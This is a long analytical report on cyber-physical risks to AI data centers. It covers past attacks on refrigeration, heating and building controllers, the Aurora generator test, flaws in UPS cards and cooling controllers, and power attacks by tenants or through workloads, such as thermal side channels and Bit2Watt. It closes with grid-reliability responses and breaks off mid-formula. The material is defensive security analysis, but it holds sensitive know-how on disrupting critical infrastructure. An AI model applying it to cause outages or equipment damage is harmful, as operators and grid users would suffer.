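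A refrigeration compressor squeezes gas into a smaller space. Liquid hardly compresses, so if enough of it gets in, the forces on the moving parts rise sharply until something bends or breaks. Liquid refrigerant can also wash the oil off the bearings, which then wear out quickly.

Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The new compressors did not match the old ones, so they had to rework the whole plant and refill it with gas. The intruder had also changed the central controller's login details, which locked the operators out.

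Profero, the company that handled the response, attributes the attack to Cyber Isnaad Front. CERT-FR lists that name as one of Shahid Kaveh's public personas, so if both are right, the same unit broke machinery in Israel and spoiled food in France a few months later. The damage may have differed because an attacker has to understand a particular plant to wreck its compressors, while defrosting works in much the same way in every store.

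Liquid refrigerant can damage the compressors in data center chillers in the same way. Manufacturers usually fit chillers with their own protective controls, so an intruder in the BMS might not be able to cause this damage. If an intruder did, the loss would be considerable even if the repair were as quick as the Israeli one. A site with 83,000 GPUs in five buildings would lose about 2.8 million GPU-hours if one building's chillers were down for a week and no other cooling was available.

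### Heating in Lviv

In January 2024, a cyberattack cut off the heating to more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, in western Ukraine, while temperatures were below freezing. The district heating company took almost two days to fix the problem. The security company Dragos described the attack that July and linked it to malware it named FrostyGoop.

A district heating system pumps hot water from a central plant to heat exchangers near the buildings it serves, where controllers regulate how much heat each building gets. It closely resembles a data center's facility water loop, except that heat flows in the opposite direction. According to Dragos, the attackers had probably entered the company's network nine months earlier through an internet-facing router that was poorly separated from the heating controllers. They first blocked the operators' view of the controllers, then sent commands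 that caused false measurements, and the system malfunctioned.

The attackers didn't try to destroy the controllers, and the heating equipment survived. But residents spent almost two days in the cold because someone had to find the fault and restore normal control. Dragos did not name a culprit but reported connections to the heating company's network from internet addresses in Moscow.

### Locked out of their own buildings

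In October 2021, a German building-automation firm lost contact with hundreds of light switches, motion detectors, shutter controllers and other devices in an office building it looked after. The trade outlet Dark Reading reported the case that December. Intruders had entered through an unsecured internet connection. They wiped about three-quarters of the devices and locked them with the system's own security password, so the firm could not simply reload the old programs. Staff had to switch the lights on and off at the circuit breakers.

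Limes Security, an Austrian company, eventually recovered the password from the memory of one of the locked devices. Without it, the firm would probably have had to replace the devices. Limes also heard of similar lockouts elsewhere in Europe.

Nothing overheated in these cases, but a repair that could have been an afternoon of reprogramming took much longer because the intruders had locked the owners out. The owners had never set the password for a security feature, which allowed the intruders to set their own. Attackers have used the same approach on refrigeration systems in Israel and water systems in the United States.

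### How closely a data center resembles these systems

These attacks are good evidence that outsiders can take over cooling and heating equipment remotely, sometimes at hundreds of sites in one night. They are much weaker evidence that the same people could get into a large AI data center, which differs from a supermarket in several important ways.

The biggest difference is probably internet exposure. The attackers in France looked for controllers that anyone could reach over the internet, and the companies that run the largest AI sites employ security teams to prevent that. A search for exposed devices would probably miss most of these sites, but it might find some other data centers. In January 2022, researchers at the security company Cyble found more than 20,000 exposed systems for managing data center equipment, including cooling controls and uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs). The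 weak point can also be outside the operator's own network. The German building had an open connection that its owner apparently didn't know about, and the French blood service was vulnerable through a supplier.

The analogy is much closer for shared vendors. Rival French chains had bought controllers from the same manufacturer, so a single method worked on all of them. Poireault (2026), in *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers*, also reported problems at at least two stores that used a second maker's devices. Competing AI developers likewise buy chillers and coolant distribution units (CDUs) from the same few companies. The two markets also overlap somewhat. Bowman (2025) reports that security researchers found ten flaws in one manufacturer's controllers, which manage whole facilities as well as refrigeration. A data center's controls are usually more customized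 than a supermarket's, so a method that worked at one operator might need changes at the next.

An attacker would also need far fewer targets. If a GPU-hour is worth $3, a site with 83,000 GPUs loses about $250,000 per hour of downtime. An outage of three or four days there would cost roughly as much as spoiling €20 million of food in 700 stores.

Data centers are better staffed than supermarkets, which are usually closed on a Sunday night and unlikely to have a refrigeration engineer on site even during the day. Large data centers have technicians on site around the clock and software that would raise an alarm as the chips warmed. But the night shift in Sydney still ran out of time, and one attack could affect every hall at once. The French retailers had a similar problem because hundreds of stores needed refrigeration specialists on the same morning. Data centers that share a maintenance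 contractor could also compete for the same technicians.

Independent interlocks protect a data center's hardware better than they protected the French stores. The fires suggest that at some sites nothing separate from the controller cut off the heat in time, although the public reports don't explain how each one started. GPUs have built-in thermal shutdown, but it doesn't protect the pumps and chillers. The Israeli compressors had no protection that stopped them in time, so a data center operator should check whether its own cutouts would work if the controller sent the wrong instructions.

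A data center is most vulnerable because it has so little time before harm occurs. If a refrigerated case holds 200 kg of food, each kilogram takes 3,500 joules to warm by one degree, and one kilowatt of heat leaks in from the store, the heat balance used earlier for a server rack shows the food warming by one degree about every 12 minutes, or 5 °C an hour. Defrost heaters would speed this up, but the 130 kW rack in that earlier example warms its coolant more than 200 times as quickly. Blood service staff had time to hear an alarm, go to a cold room and move its contents. With an AI rack, they would have had about a minute if the coolant was still moving, and less if it had stopped.

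An alarm alone therefore can't protect a training run the way it protected the blood. The operator needs an automatic backup that acts within seconds, such as a pump on a separate controller, or enough stored cold water to give people time to respond. An attack on a data center's cooling would probably stop work much sooner than the attack on the supermarkets ruined food. It would probably also do less permanent damage, unless it broke the machinery, because a training run can restart from its last checkpoint once the cooling is back.

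## Laboratory tests of power and cooling equipment

Researchers have deliberately destroyed a large diesel generator, showing that commands alone can wreck heavy machinery. In newer tests, researchers took control of UPS network cards and cooling controllers of the kinds that data centers use. These tests show that outsiders could have taken over some data center equipment, but the researchers didn't connect the equipment they tested to a working plant. Nobody knows how often such control would cause an outage.

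### The Aurora test

In early March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government research center, wrecked a diesel generator by repeatedly connecting it to the grid out of step. They ran the test, which became known as Aurora, for the Department of Homeland Security. CNN broadcast a video of it that September.

All the generators on a grid turn in step. Before one joins, its voltage has to match the grid's in size and frequency, and the two voltages have to rise and fall together. The angle by which they are out of step is the phase difference. If two sources have the same voltage V and a phase difference δ, the voltage between them at the moment of connection is

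2 × V × sin(δ ÷ 2)

When the generator and the grid are 10 degrees out of phase, the voltage difference between them is about 17% of V, the voltage of each. At 60 degrees it equals V. A larger difference drives more current between the generator and the grid. EPRI's *Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (2011), from the US power industry's research institute, explains that this current suddenly twists the generator's shaft and can damage it.

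INL had already damaged a small motor in this way in 2006, according to Control Global's *18 years later*. The 2007 machine was much bigger, with a 5,000-horsepower engine (Control Global's *Aurora is real and still not being addressed*). *Common Questions and Answers Addressing the Aurora Vulnerability* (Zeller, 2011) describes more than a dozen jolts, as pieces flew off the coupling between the engine and the generator and white smoke filled the room. The twisting force reportedly reached five times its normal level. The generator was damaged and the engine was beyond repair, but instruments on the surrounding grid recorded no noticeable effect.

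Accounts disagree about whether the team disabled a protective function in the relay. Zeller, whose employer makes protective relays, says the relay could check whether the two sides were in step, but the team had turned that function off as part of the simulated attack. He adds that the test had no cutouts for vibration or overspeed. *What You Need to Know (and Don't) About the AURORA Vulnerability*, a 2013 Power Magazine article by four specialists working on Aurora protection, says the team disabled nothing, and Control Global also says the team used the relays' existing settings.

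Zeller concluded that standard generator protection was not enough to stop a well-executed attack, so the dispute over whether ordinary protection would have prevented the damage matters less. If he is right that it would have, an attacker would have to defeat the relay before damaging the generator. EPRI, which doesn't sell relays, also found a possible gap in the usual practice.

The test was not an attack over the internet, and it did not show that breaking in would be easy. Zeller complains that the demonstration treated the security barriers as trivial. An intruder would need to understand the local power system and get past the relay's passwords, and the relay would normally alert an operator when someone gained access to its programming. Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020) reports that the security company Dragos called an Aurora-like effect extremely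 difficult or impossible in 2019.

Power Magazine lists data centers among the electricity customers at risk, because a bad connection can damage large motors as well as generators. Most data center generators are off and disconnected from the grid nearly all the time, and the grid can't harm them this way while they're disconnected. The test is more relevant to AI sites that run their own generators alongside the grid. Even at those sites, losing a generator would stop computation only if the grid and the remaining generators couldn't carry the load.

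### How protection changed after Aurora

The grid reliability body NERC first notified the industry in June 2007. In October 2010 it followed up with a recommendation and asked nearly 1,900 utilities and generator owners to report their progress every six months until they had dealt with the problem. NERC (2010) divided the remedies into better protection engineering and better electronic and physical security. It required owners to report but not to adopt any particular remedy.

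Zeller mainly recommended checking for synchronism at every breaker that could join two parts of the system, including those that staff operate by hand. Many sites checked only at the generator's own breaker. He also suggested a short delay before a breaker can close again, and a second relay, with no network connection, that can block the breaker from closing. The second relay is an independent interlock of the kind that limited the harm in the Triton attack.

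In a presentation to customers of an American transmission company, Francis (2011) warned against protection schemes so complicated that they cause more problems than they fix. For example, a check that wrongly blocked a breaker could prolong a blackout.

It isn't clear how many owners followed the advice. Power Magazine reported in 2013 that only two utilities were fitting devices made for the purpose, although each device cost less than a few thousand dollars. People who worked for those utilities or supported their projects wrote the article, so they had an interest in wider adoption. Their count also leaves out owners who made changes to existing relays, which Zeller thought would often be enough. NERC's federal partners restricted access to the technical details, which makes it harder for outsiders to check how many owners acted.

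### UPS network cards

Researchers have since studied UPSs, which are attractive targets because every server behind one depends on it. *Like Lightning from the Cloud* (Levy, 2022) presented three critical flaws in APC's Smart-UPS line that could let attackers take over the units remotely and cause physical damage. APC's owner, Schneider Electric, began releasing fixes in March 2022. That month NCSC Ireland (2022), the Irish government's cybersecurity center, warned that attackers might disable or destroy UPSs or cut power to the equipment connected to them. It told organizations to find all their UPSs immediately and make sure none were accessible from the internet.

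The most relevant recent work, *Attacking UPS Network Cards to Take Down Data Centers* by the security company Claroty, examines an optional card that lets staff monitor and control a Vertiv UPS over a network. Claroty found one flaw that let an outsider in without a valid password and another that could let an attacker run software on the card. CISA's *Vertiv Liebert RDU101 and UNITY* scored both flaws 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

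Claroty published its account in June 2026, but Vertiv's fixes were available by May 20, 2025, when CISA issued an advisory saying it knew of no public exploitation. The flaws therefore threaten only owners who have gone more than a year without installing the updates, although there may be many such owners.

The researchers couldn't afford a whole UPS, so they bought a second-hand card and ran it from a bench power supply. They got into the card's control page and found they could change its settings. Claroty says an attacker could use this access to switch off a UPS's output, which would cut power to everything it feeds, and that the flaw could affect an entire data center.

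This is a reasonable inference for a single UPS, because switching off the output is one of the card's normal functions. Attackers in Ukraine also misused UPS management interfaces in 2015. The claim about an entire data center goes far beyond what was tested. A large site has many UPSs, and important servers commonly draw power from two. An attacker would have to switch off enough UPSs at about the same time, which would be easier if they all used the same model of unpatched card and were on the same network.

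### Cooling controllers

Claroty's *Turning Up the Heat* reports five flaws in Trane's Tracer SC+, a controller for heating, ventilation and air conditioning in data centers and other buildings. The worst could give an outsider full control of the device without a valid login. Another could crash it, and a third exposed information about the building's equipment. The last two involved login details and encryption keys that Trane built into its devices.

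Trane released a corrected version on March 1, 2026, which fixes three of the flaws. Trane addressed the two involving built-in secrets with extra security controls, partly in its cloud service. CISA's *Trane Tracer SC, Tracer SC+, and Tracer Concierge* (2026), published on March 12, reported no known public exploitation.

An attacker can exploit the worst flaw only if someone has turned on a remote diagnostic service, which is off by default. Claroty doesn't say how many owners have turned it on. It also doesn't report testing the controller with a real chiller, so its warning that an attacker could overheat a data center is another inference.

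Severity scores for these flaws can be misleading. CISA gives the worst flaw 8.1 out of 10, while *CVE-2026-28252*, from Action1, a company that sells patching software, gives it both 9.2 and 9.8. Different versions of the scoring system probably explain some of the difference. Action1 also calls the flaw a "zero day", a term for a flaw that becomes known before there is a fix, although Trane released its fix before CISA's advisory. The scores describe how much harm a flaw could do to the device, but they don't account for whether the owner uses the diagnostic service or whether the controller runs a chiller or an office fan.

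Flaws in building controllers are not unusual. Trane Technologies' *Product Security* lists eight entries since 2016, four of which involve Tracer controllers. A 2017 entry also concerns built-in login details, in a different product. Manufacturers with shorter lists aren't necessarily safer, because a company that invites researchers to report flaws will probably hear about more of them.

### Controllers that accept anyone's commands

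An attacker who can reach a controller often doesn't need to exploit a flaw, because many controllers use protocols without authentication, so they can't verify who sent a command. These protocols are usually Modbus, which dates from 1979, and BACnet, which ASHRAE published for building equipment in 1995. A pump controller that receives a correctly written command changes the pump's speed whether the command came from the operator or an intruder. These protocols usually lack encryption too, so anyone on the network can read the messages.

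Engineers designed the protocols for small, closed networks where they assumed every device could be trusted. A forgotten password could also have kept an engineer from stopping a pump in an emergency. Censys' *Who's Knocking on Your PLC?* points out that many devices using these protocols are now on the internet, where not every device can be trusted.

The weakness is in the design of the BACnet protocol, so a software update can't easily fix it. BACnet has had a secure version since 2019, but the devices at both ends must support it. Owners of older equipment mostly have to rely on keeping unauthorized users off the network.

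### Why fixes arrive slowly

Owners can take years to install a manufacturer's fix, partly because an update requires downtime and can cause a malfunction. In a liquid-cooled AI hall, staff would want to move the cooling load to a spare coolant distribution unit (CDU) before each update. At one CDU a night, updating the 25 in a system like the Frontier supercomputer would take almost a month. Updating them all at once would be faster, but a bad update could then stop every CDU.

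### How exposed data centers are

The claim that nearly 90% of data center building systems use insecure protocols comes from Claroty's *State of CPS Security*, published on July 29, 2026. Claroty analyzed about 750,000 devices, including 66,395 in building management systems (BMSs). The table gives its figures for the main kinds of plant equipment. A known exploited flaw is one that attackers have already used somewhere.

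| Equipment | Devices | Insecure protocols | Outdated software | Known exploited flaws | Directly on the internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMSs | 66,395 | 88% | 40% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| UPSs | 16,057 | 86% | 23% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Power monitoring | 30,610 | 82% | 59% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Industrial controllers | 81,420 | 85% | 48% | 14% | 0.8% |

Nearly all of these devices use insecure protocols, but very few can be reached directly from the internet. In Claroty's data, only one of 3,695 data center cooling and ventilation devices was directly exposed. In the French supermarkets, by contrast, intruders found more than a thousand exposed dashboards.

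Claroty puts more emphasis on indirect routes. It says 18% of data center infrastructure devices, and a third of those for cooling and ventilation, are "one hop" from a system with a risky internet connection. An attacker would have to take over that system first and then get through any firewall between the two, so the share of devices reachable this way is at most 18% and may be much lower.

Claroty says that its sample covers some of the world's biggest data centers, but it doesn't say how many data centers it studied, how it chose them or how many do AI work. They probably belong to its customers, who may take security more seriously than most operators, or may have hired Claroty because they had problems. The report also uses two different totals for BMSs without explaining why, and it gives the share of infrastructure directly on the internet as 0.4%, but its own counts give 0.6%.

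Such figures can differ greatly depending on whether researchers count organizations or devices. In 2025 Claroty found that 75% of organizations had building systems with known exploited flaws (Security Magazine's *75% of Organizations' Building Systems Affected by Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025)). This can be consistent with the table's figure of 1.2% of BMS devices, because one organization can have many devices. If each device has a 1% chance of having such a flaw, an organization with 140 devices has a 76% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁴⁰) of having at least one affected device. The 75% figure is still meaningful because an attacker may need only one way in, but it doesn't imply that most devices are vulnerable.

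Forescout's *The global threat evolution of internet-exposed OT/ICS* reports that the number of exposed devices using Tridium Fox, another building protocol, fell by 70% after 2017, but the number of exposed Modbus devices rose by 48% over the same period. Some of the reductions the report recorded coincided with warnings from researchers and governments.

### How often strangers probe industrial devices

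Devices on the internet constantly receive suspicious traffic. From September to November 2025, the security company Cato Networks saw suspicious Modbus traffic aimed at 14,426 internet addresses in 70 countries, with the US the most common target (Waizel and Osmani, 2026, *Global Campaign Discovered with Modbus PLCs Targeted and China-Geolocated Infrastructure Observed*).

Nearly all of the traffic consisted of requests to read data from the devices. About 235,500 of these requests came from 233 sources, but one source sent about 158,100 of them, or two-thirds, to a single target. The most dangerous traffic was 3,240 attempts to change values inside controllers, since a changed value can alter what a machine does. These attempts all came from one address. Waizel and Osmani couldn't see whether any of them worked. Some of the traffic came through China, but they caution that this doesn't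 reveal who sent it.

The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of the number of attackers. It also provides little information about data centers in particular, because Waizel and Osmani don't list them separately. Manufacturers were the largest group of targets, at 18%.

In late 2025 Censys, which maps devices on the internet, set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected industrial controller. In nine days the decoy received 764 contacts from 188 addresses, and about a quarter of the visitors showed some knowledge of industrial protocols. A few Modbus messages looked like attempts to exploit or crash the device, but Censys saw no confirmed attempt to take control in that test or in a second one lasting four weeks.

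These results are compatible. Attempts to change settings made up only about 1.4% of the requests Cato counted and all came from one source, so a single decoy could easily have received none. Both companies found that most visitors were looking for devices and collecting information, which is also what an attacker would do first.

Attackers' claims are weaker evidence. Claroty's July report repeats an April 2026 claim by Killnet, a Russian hacktivist group, that it had access to 120,000 UPSs on 6,000 networks. Hacktivists often exaggerate, and Claroty doesn't mention any equipment that lost power as a result.

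### From a flaw to an outage

A flaw stops computation only if several other things go wrong, and a severity score of 9.8 doesn't measure how likely those things are. Suppose, using invented numbers, an attacker has a 10% chance of reaching an unpatched controller, a 50% chance of then sending a command that stops the equipment, and a 20% chance that the site can't keep running without that equipment. The chance of an outage is 10% × 50% × 20%, or 1%. A skilled attacker with months to prepare would have a better chance.

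Claroty makes the good counterargument that spare units often have the same weaknesses as the equipment they back up. If the attacker can stop the spares with the same command, the last figure might be 80% instead of 20%, and the chance of an outage would rise to 4%. The spare chillers in Sydney failed because of this common-cause problem. A flaw that affects every unit at a site is therefore much more worrying than one that affects a single unit, even if both have the same score.

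Interlocks wouldn't change these odds much, because they mostly protect equipment by shutting it down. They matter more for preventing lasting damage. The Aurora test is the main laboratory evidence of such damage, and experts still disagree about which protections were working during it.

Most of these findings come from companies that sell security products or services and so benefit commercially from alarming results. The flaws are well established, because Vertiv and Trane issued fixes and CISA published advisories, but the claims about their consequences have not been confirmed in this way. CISA's advisories say that an attacker could disable or take over the affected products, but not that a data center would go down. Neither manufacturer responded to Facilities Dive's request for comment. The tests looked only for software mistakes, not for the hidden components that some people suspect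 are in imported equipment.

An operator could learn much more by testing a complete UPS with a load bank, a set of heaters that draws as much power as the servers would. Data centers already use load banks to test new halls before the servers arrive. Staff could send one UPS a shutdown command and see whether the other carried the load, then stop a cooling controller and time how long the hall stayed cool. They would need to repeat the test after any major change, because the result depends on the site's wiring and settings.

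## Experiments and simulations of attacks through the computing workload

A paying customer can strain a data center's power or cooling by timing heavy computing work, without breaking into any control system. In simulations, such customers overloaded small shared data centers and destabilized small solar-powered grids. No public experiment has stopped a working data center this way, and most differences between the largest AI sites and the simulated ones make the attack harder.

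### Selling more power than the equipment can deliver

Many companies keep their own servers in colocation data centers, which are buildings run by another company. The operator supplies power and cooling, and each tenant rents a share. Tenants rarely need their full shares at the same moment, so operators often oversubscribe their power, renting out more than their equipment can deliver.

Suppose an operator's equipment can deliver 200 kW, and the operator rents 30 kW to each of eight tenants, or 240 kW in total. Contracts commonly limit a tenant's ordinary use to 80% of its share, or 24 kW, and allow the full share only occasionally. If all eight tenants draw 24 kW, the total is 192 kW. If one of them goes up to 30 kW, the total is 198 kW, which is still within the limit. If a second tenant does the same, the total reaches 204 kW, which is more than the equipment can deliver, although no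 tenant has broken its contract.

Breakers tolerate a small overload for a while but trip if it lasts several minutes. A malicious tenant in this example can cause an overload only by using its full share while its neighbors happen to be busy, and it normally can't see their power meters.

### Power attacks guided by heat

A tenant might get around this by measuring the warm air that drifts over from its neighbors' servers, as Islam, Ren and Wierman found in *Exploiting a Thermal Side Channel for Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers* (2017). They simulated the airflow in a room where the operator had sold 240 kW of power but could supply only 200 kW, using power records partly from Facebook and Baidu servers. The attacker rented 30 kW and, to avoid suspicion, attacked no more than 10% of the time.

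The simulated attacker caught 54% of the moments when its full power could overload the room, while attacking at random 10% of the time would have caught only about 10% of them. Of its attempts, 53% succeeded, meaning that they overloaded the equipment for at least five minutes, whether or not anything then failed.

An overload that long would probably cut the power in a data center with no spare equipment, but in one with two complete power systems it only uses up the spare capacity. Suppose the two systems fail independently and are both down 0.005% of the time, or about 26 minutes a year. Each must then be down about 0.7% of the time, because 0.7% × 0.7% is about 0.005%. During an overload the site needs both systems, so the chance of an outage rises from 0.005% to about 1.4%, the chance that at least one is down.

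An attacker who kept the site overloaded 5% of the time would, by this formula, increase downtime from 26 minutes to about 6.6 hours a year. That would be a serious problem for the operator, but the attacker would have little control over when the outages happened.

The best defense in the simulations was heat containment, enclosing the aisles between racks so that hot air can't reach other tenants' servers. When it stopped 99% of the hot air from recirculating, the attacker did only slightly better than by guessing. Randomly changing the temperature of the supply air hardly helped. Operators can also sell less power, which costs them revenue, or watch which tenants contribute most to the peaks.

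Liquid cooling should have a similar effect to containment. In the GB200 rack discussed earlier, liquid carries away 115 of the 132 kW of heat, so a neighbor would have much less warm air to measure. The neighbor might still find another way to estimate when the site was busy.

### Heat hidden from the power meter

Colocation operators usually estimate a tenant's heat output from its power meter, because nearly all the electricity a server uses becomes heat. A server with a built-in battery can give off more heat than the meter shows. For example, the meter might show 200 watts while the server draws another 100 watts from its battery and gives off 300 watts of heat.

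In *Heat Behind the Meter* (2021), Shao, Islam and Ren simulated an attack on a very small data center with 40 servers and 8 kW of power and cooling. The attacker rented a tenth of the capacity and hid batteries in its servers that could add 1 kW of heat. At full load, the extra heat raised the servers' intake air from 27 °C to 32 °C in less than four minutes, causing an emergency in which the operator made every tenant cut its power. Over a simulated year, the site spent more than 3% of the time, or at least 11 days, in such emergencies, while attacks at random times caused none.

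A stronger attack, with 3 kW of hidden heat, raised the air temperature above 45 °C, the point at which the site shuts down automatically. Cutting the other tenants' power did not prevent this.

Shao and colleagues checked their heat model against a real rack of 14 servers, and its temperatures closely matched the measured ones. They ran the attacks only in simulation and considered them fairly easy to detect. An operator can look for batteries when a tenant moves in, compare power readings with temperatures, or use airflow meters and thermal cameras to find servers that give off too much heat.

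The attack would be much harder to hide at a large site. To add the same proportion of heat to a 150 MW data center, an attacker would need almost 19 MW of hidden heat and nearly 4 MWh of batteries. Attacking one hall would take less, but still far more than anyone could easily hide in a few servers.

### Sites with one AI developer

At many large AI sites, one company owns all the servers, so it doesn't face attacks from other tenants. It can also reduce its servers' power in an emergency, which a colocation operator can't do because the tenants own the servers.

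Such a company may still oversubscribe its power. Meta oversubscribes its 150 MW site by 8% and relies on the power caps described earlier to prevent overloads. Capping slows computation surprisingly little. When Ardestani and colleagues lowered a GB200's power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts, the chip used almost 17% less power but lost only 5% of its performance.

Cloud companies that rent out GPUs fall between these two cases. Unrelated customers share the power equipment, but the cloud company owns the servers and can cap their power use. An attacker might exploit the caps by running a job that pushes a switchboard to its limit, which could slow other customers' GPUs on the same switchboard. Each slowed GPU would then slow the rest of its training job. Meta's software reduces this problem by slowing small jobs before large ones. A cloud company could instead start with the customer whose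 power use had just risen.

The main remaining danger at a single-company site is an intruder who takes over the software that assigns jobs and so could control far more GPUs than any ordinary customer. Power caps would still protect the switchboards unless the intruder could change the caps too.

### Why training makes power swing

An AI training job can disturb the grid even when no one intends it to, and an attacker might run one to do so on purpose. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, uses measurements from a large Microsoft training job to explain the problem.

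The GPUs in a training job calculate and pause together. Their power draw can fall almost to the idle level while they exchange results or save a checkpoint.

Synchronization matters more than the size of any one GPU's power swing. If 10,000 GPUs each vary by about 0.5 kW independently, most of the variation cancels and the total typically varies by about 50 kW (0.5 kW times the square root of 10,000). If they all vary together, the total varies by 5,000 kW, which is 100 times as much.

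Large swings in power demand cause two problems for the grid. Power plants can't follow them, because generators take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, according to NVIDIA. Repeated swings can also cause resonance, in which small pushes at the right frequency build up a large motion. The shafts of large turbines and the long power lines between regions each respond strongly at certain frequencies. Prolonged resonance can weaken or break a turbine's shaft.

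In January 2019, the output of a malfunctioning power plant in Florida swung by about 200 MW, setting off oscillations on the grid that stopped only when the plant was disconnected. The oscillations caused no serious disruption, but Choukse and colleagues warn that a very large training job could produce bigger swings in power.

### Smoothing the swings

Choukse and colleagues compared three ways to smooth a training job's power.

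| Method | How it works | Main drawback | How the team tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler work | Software gives GPUs dummy calculations during pauses | Slows training by up to 5%, and a crash in the filler can crash the job | On real GPUs |
| Minimum power in the GPU | The chip keeps its power above a floor and limits how fast it changes | Used 10.5% more energy in one case | A test program on real GB200s, and a simulated training job |
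| Storage in the rack | Batteries or capacitors charge during pauses and discharge during calculation | Takes up space and costs more | Simulation only |

They recommended combining rack storage with smoothing in the GPUs. As a backup, fast monitoring would slow or disconnect servers if a dangerous oscillation still got through.

The minimum-power feature cannot eliminate power swings, because the floor on a GB200 can be no higher than 90% of the chip's rated power, while short peaks can reach 110%. A 100 MW job could therefore still swing by 20 MW, too much for a utility that allows only 10 MW.

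It isn't clear how long the feature lasts, either. Choukse and colleagues thought its expected life was reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five-year service life. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts the life of the smoothing features in some newer NVIDIA racks at one to two years, depending on use. Oracle chose to run filler work in software instead.

Meta made the same choice, and its results are the best evidence that smoothing works at full scale. On a training cluster that spanned the whole site, its filler software completely removed the pulses that training caused and reduced performance by less than 3%.

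Rack hardware can also turn a sudden drop in power into a gradual one. Jensen and colleagues designed their hardware to spread the change over 30 seconds or more. If the 50,000-GPU job in their example went from 35 MW to 7 MW and stayed there, a 30-second change would average 56 MW a minute. That would just meet the limit of 60 MW a minute that Song and colleagues report for Denmark, but far exceed the limit of 10 MW a minute in Alberta, Canada.

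These methods differ more in security than in performance. Filler software works only if the customer runs it, and a malicious customer wouldn't. A cloud company can itself set a minimum power level in the GPUs, and rack storage works whatever the customer is running. Filler software may be enough for a developer that trusts all its jobs, but a cloud company that rents to strangers needs protection that its customers can't turn off.

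### The July 2024 load loss

On July 10, 2024, an equipment failure on a high-voltage line caused about 1,500 MW of data center load in Northern Virginia to disconnect from the grid almost simultaneously. Automatic equipment tried several times to restore the line, and each attempt caused another brief dip in voltage. NERC later published a review of the event.

The data centers' own protection systems then disconnected about 60 data centers from the grid. UPSs can cover a short dip and then return to grid power, but many of the UPSs also counted the dips. After several in quick succession, they switched the servers to backup power and kept them there. Staff had to reconnect many of the data centers by hand, which took hours.

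The servers mostly kept running, so the event was a bigger problem for the grid than for computing. Power plants were suddenly producing 1,500 MW more than customers were using. The grid's frequency rose from 60 hertz to about 60.05, and its voltage rose until operators lowered it, but no other customers lost power.

This was a common-cause failure, like the one that stopped the chillers in Sydney. Each UPS worked as configured, but many sites had similar settings and were exposed to the same dips. EE Power's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* adds that cooling equipment and backup generator controls can also disconnect quickly during short disturbances.

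The 1,500 MW drop gives a sense of the scale an attacker would need, although no attacker was involved and the computing workload didn't cause it. To cause a drop that large through workloads alone, someone would have to make ten sites like Meta's, with about 830,000 GPUs in total, go from full power to zero at the same moment. The grid survived a drop of that size, but it might cope less well when already under strain.

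### What NERC has asked for since

NERC (2026) says that planning studies failed to predict losses like this one. In September 2025, NERC sent the industry recommendations for connecting and operating large loads. The replies showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures.

NERC followed this with its May 4, 2026 alert, issued at its most urgent level. It had used that level only twice before in its 58-year history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). Computing loads had also disconnected unexpectedly in Texas before the alert.

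The alert lists seven actions for grid companies. Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors* describes several of them:

- Model how large computing loads behave during a disturbance, and study their effect on the grid.
- Test new sites as they connect.
- Analyze whether a site will ride through a short disturbance, meaning that it stays connected.
- Install recorders detailed enough to show what happened within a fault.
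- Set up ways for grid operators and data centers to communicate.

Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), written for the law firm's clients, explains that these actions are not mandatory standards and that NERC can't penalize a company for ignoring them. NERC's July update, however, says that companies "must implement" them. The companies did have to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and answer 33 questions by August 3.

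The alert also went to grid companies rather than data centers, because NERC's standards did not cover data centers directly. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) proposes registering large computing loads, which would make them subject to its standards. The proposed definition in NYSRC's *Recent NERC Action on Large Load Report* (2026) includes companies that host other people's servers, so the rules would apply to a colocation operator even if its tenants owned the servers.

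Local rules vary in the meantime. Song and colleagues compared nine grid operators and found that Texas, Alberta and several European countries required large loads to ride through short disturbances. PJM, whose grid includes Northern Virginia, did not.

NERC's actions deal with ordinary faults, but some would also limit the effects of deliberate ones, because a data center that stays connected through a voltage dip doesn't make the disturbance worse.

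### Bit2Watt

*Bit2Watt*, a study by researchers at Zhejiang University, reports the most alarming results on deliberate attacks. In the attack it describes, a customer rents GPUs and makes their power draw rise and fall very quickly, with no special access and using only permitted software. The study combines measurements on real equipment with much larger simulations.

The researchers were mainly concerned about grids that depend on inverter-based resources, which are solar, wind or battery sources connected through power electronics rather than a spinning generator. A generator's heavy rotor naturally resists sudden changes, but an inverter has no rotor and depends on its control software to respond correctly.

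They first changed the voltage supplied to a room with about 100 GPUs by more than 10% and found that the room's power draw changed by only about 1%. Equipment that behaves this way draws more current when the voltage falls, which lowers the voltage a little further and tends to amplify a disturbance. A simple heater would instead draw less current, which would help to dampen the disturbance.

They then simulated a 1 MW local power system in which GPUs made up about a quarter of the load. When inverters supplied 90% of the power and 1,000 GPUs changed their power draw in perfect synchrony, current distortion reached 46.8% and the damping ratio fell to −0.27.

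Distortion measures how far the current departs from a smooth wave. Engineers split the current into a main wave at the grid's own frequency and a set of faster waves called harmonics. Total harmonic distortion is the combined size of the harmonics divided by the size of the main wave:

distortion = √(H₂² + H₃² + H₄² + …) ÷ H₁

The standard that the researchers cite recommends no more than 13%. Because the waves combine as squares, 46.8% makes the total current √(1 + 0.468²), or about 1.10 times the main wave. That produces about 22% more heat in a simple wire, so the researchers overstate the effect when they interpret 46.8% as meaning that nearly half the current does no useful work and becomes heat. Transformers and UPSs would heat up somewhat more than a simple wire because they resist higher-frequency currents more strongly. The extra heat could trip protective equipment or shorten its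 life.

The damping ratio describes whether an oscillation dies away. For a ratio ζ, each swing differs from the one before it by a factor of

e^(−2πζ ÷ √(1 − ζ²))

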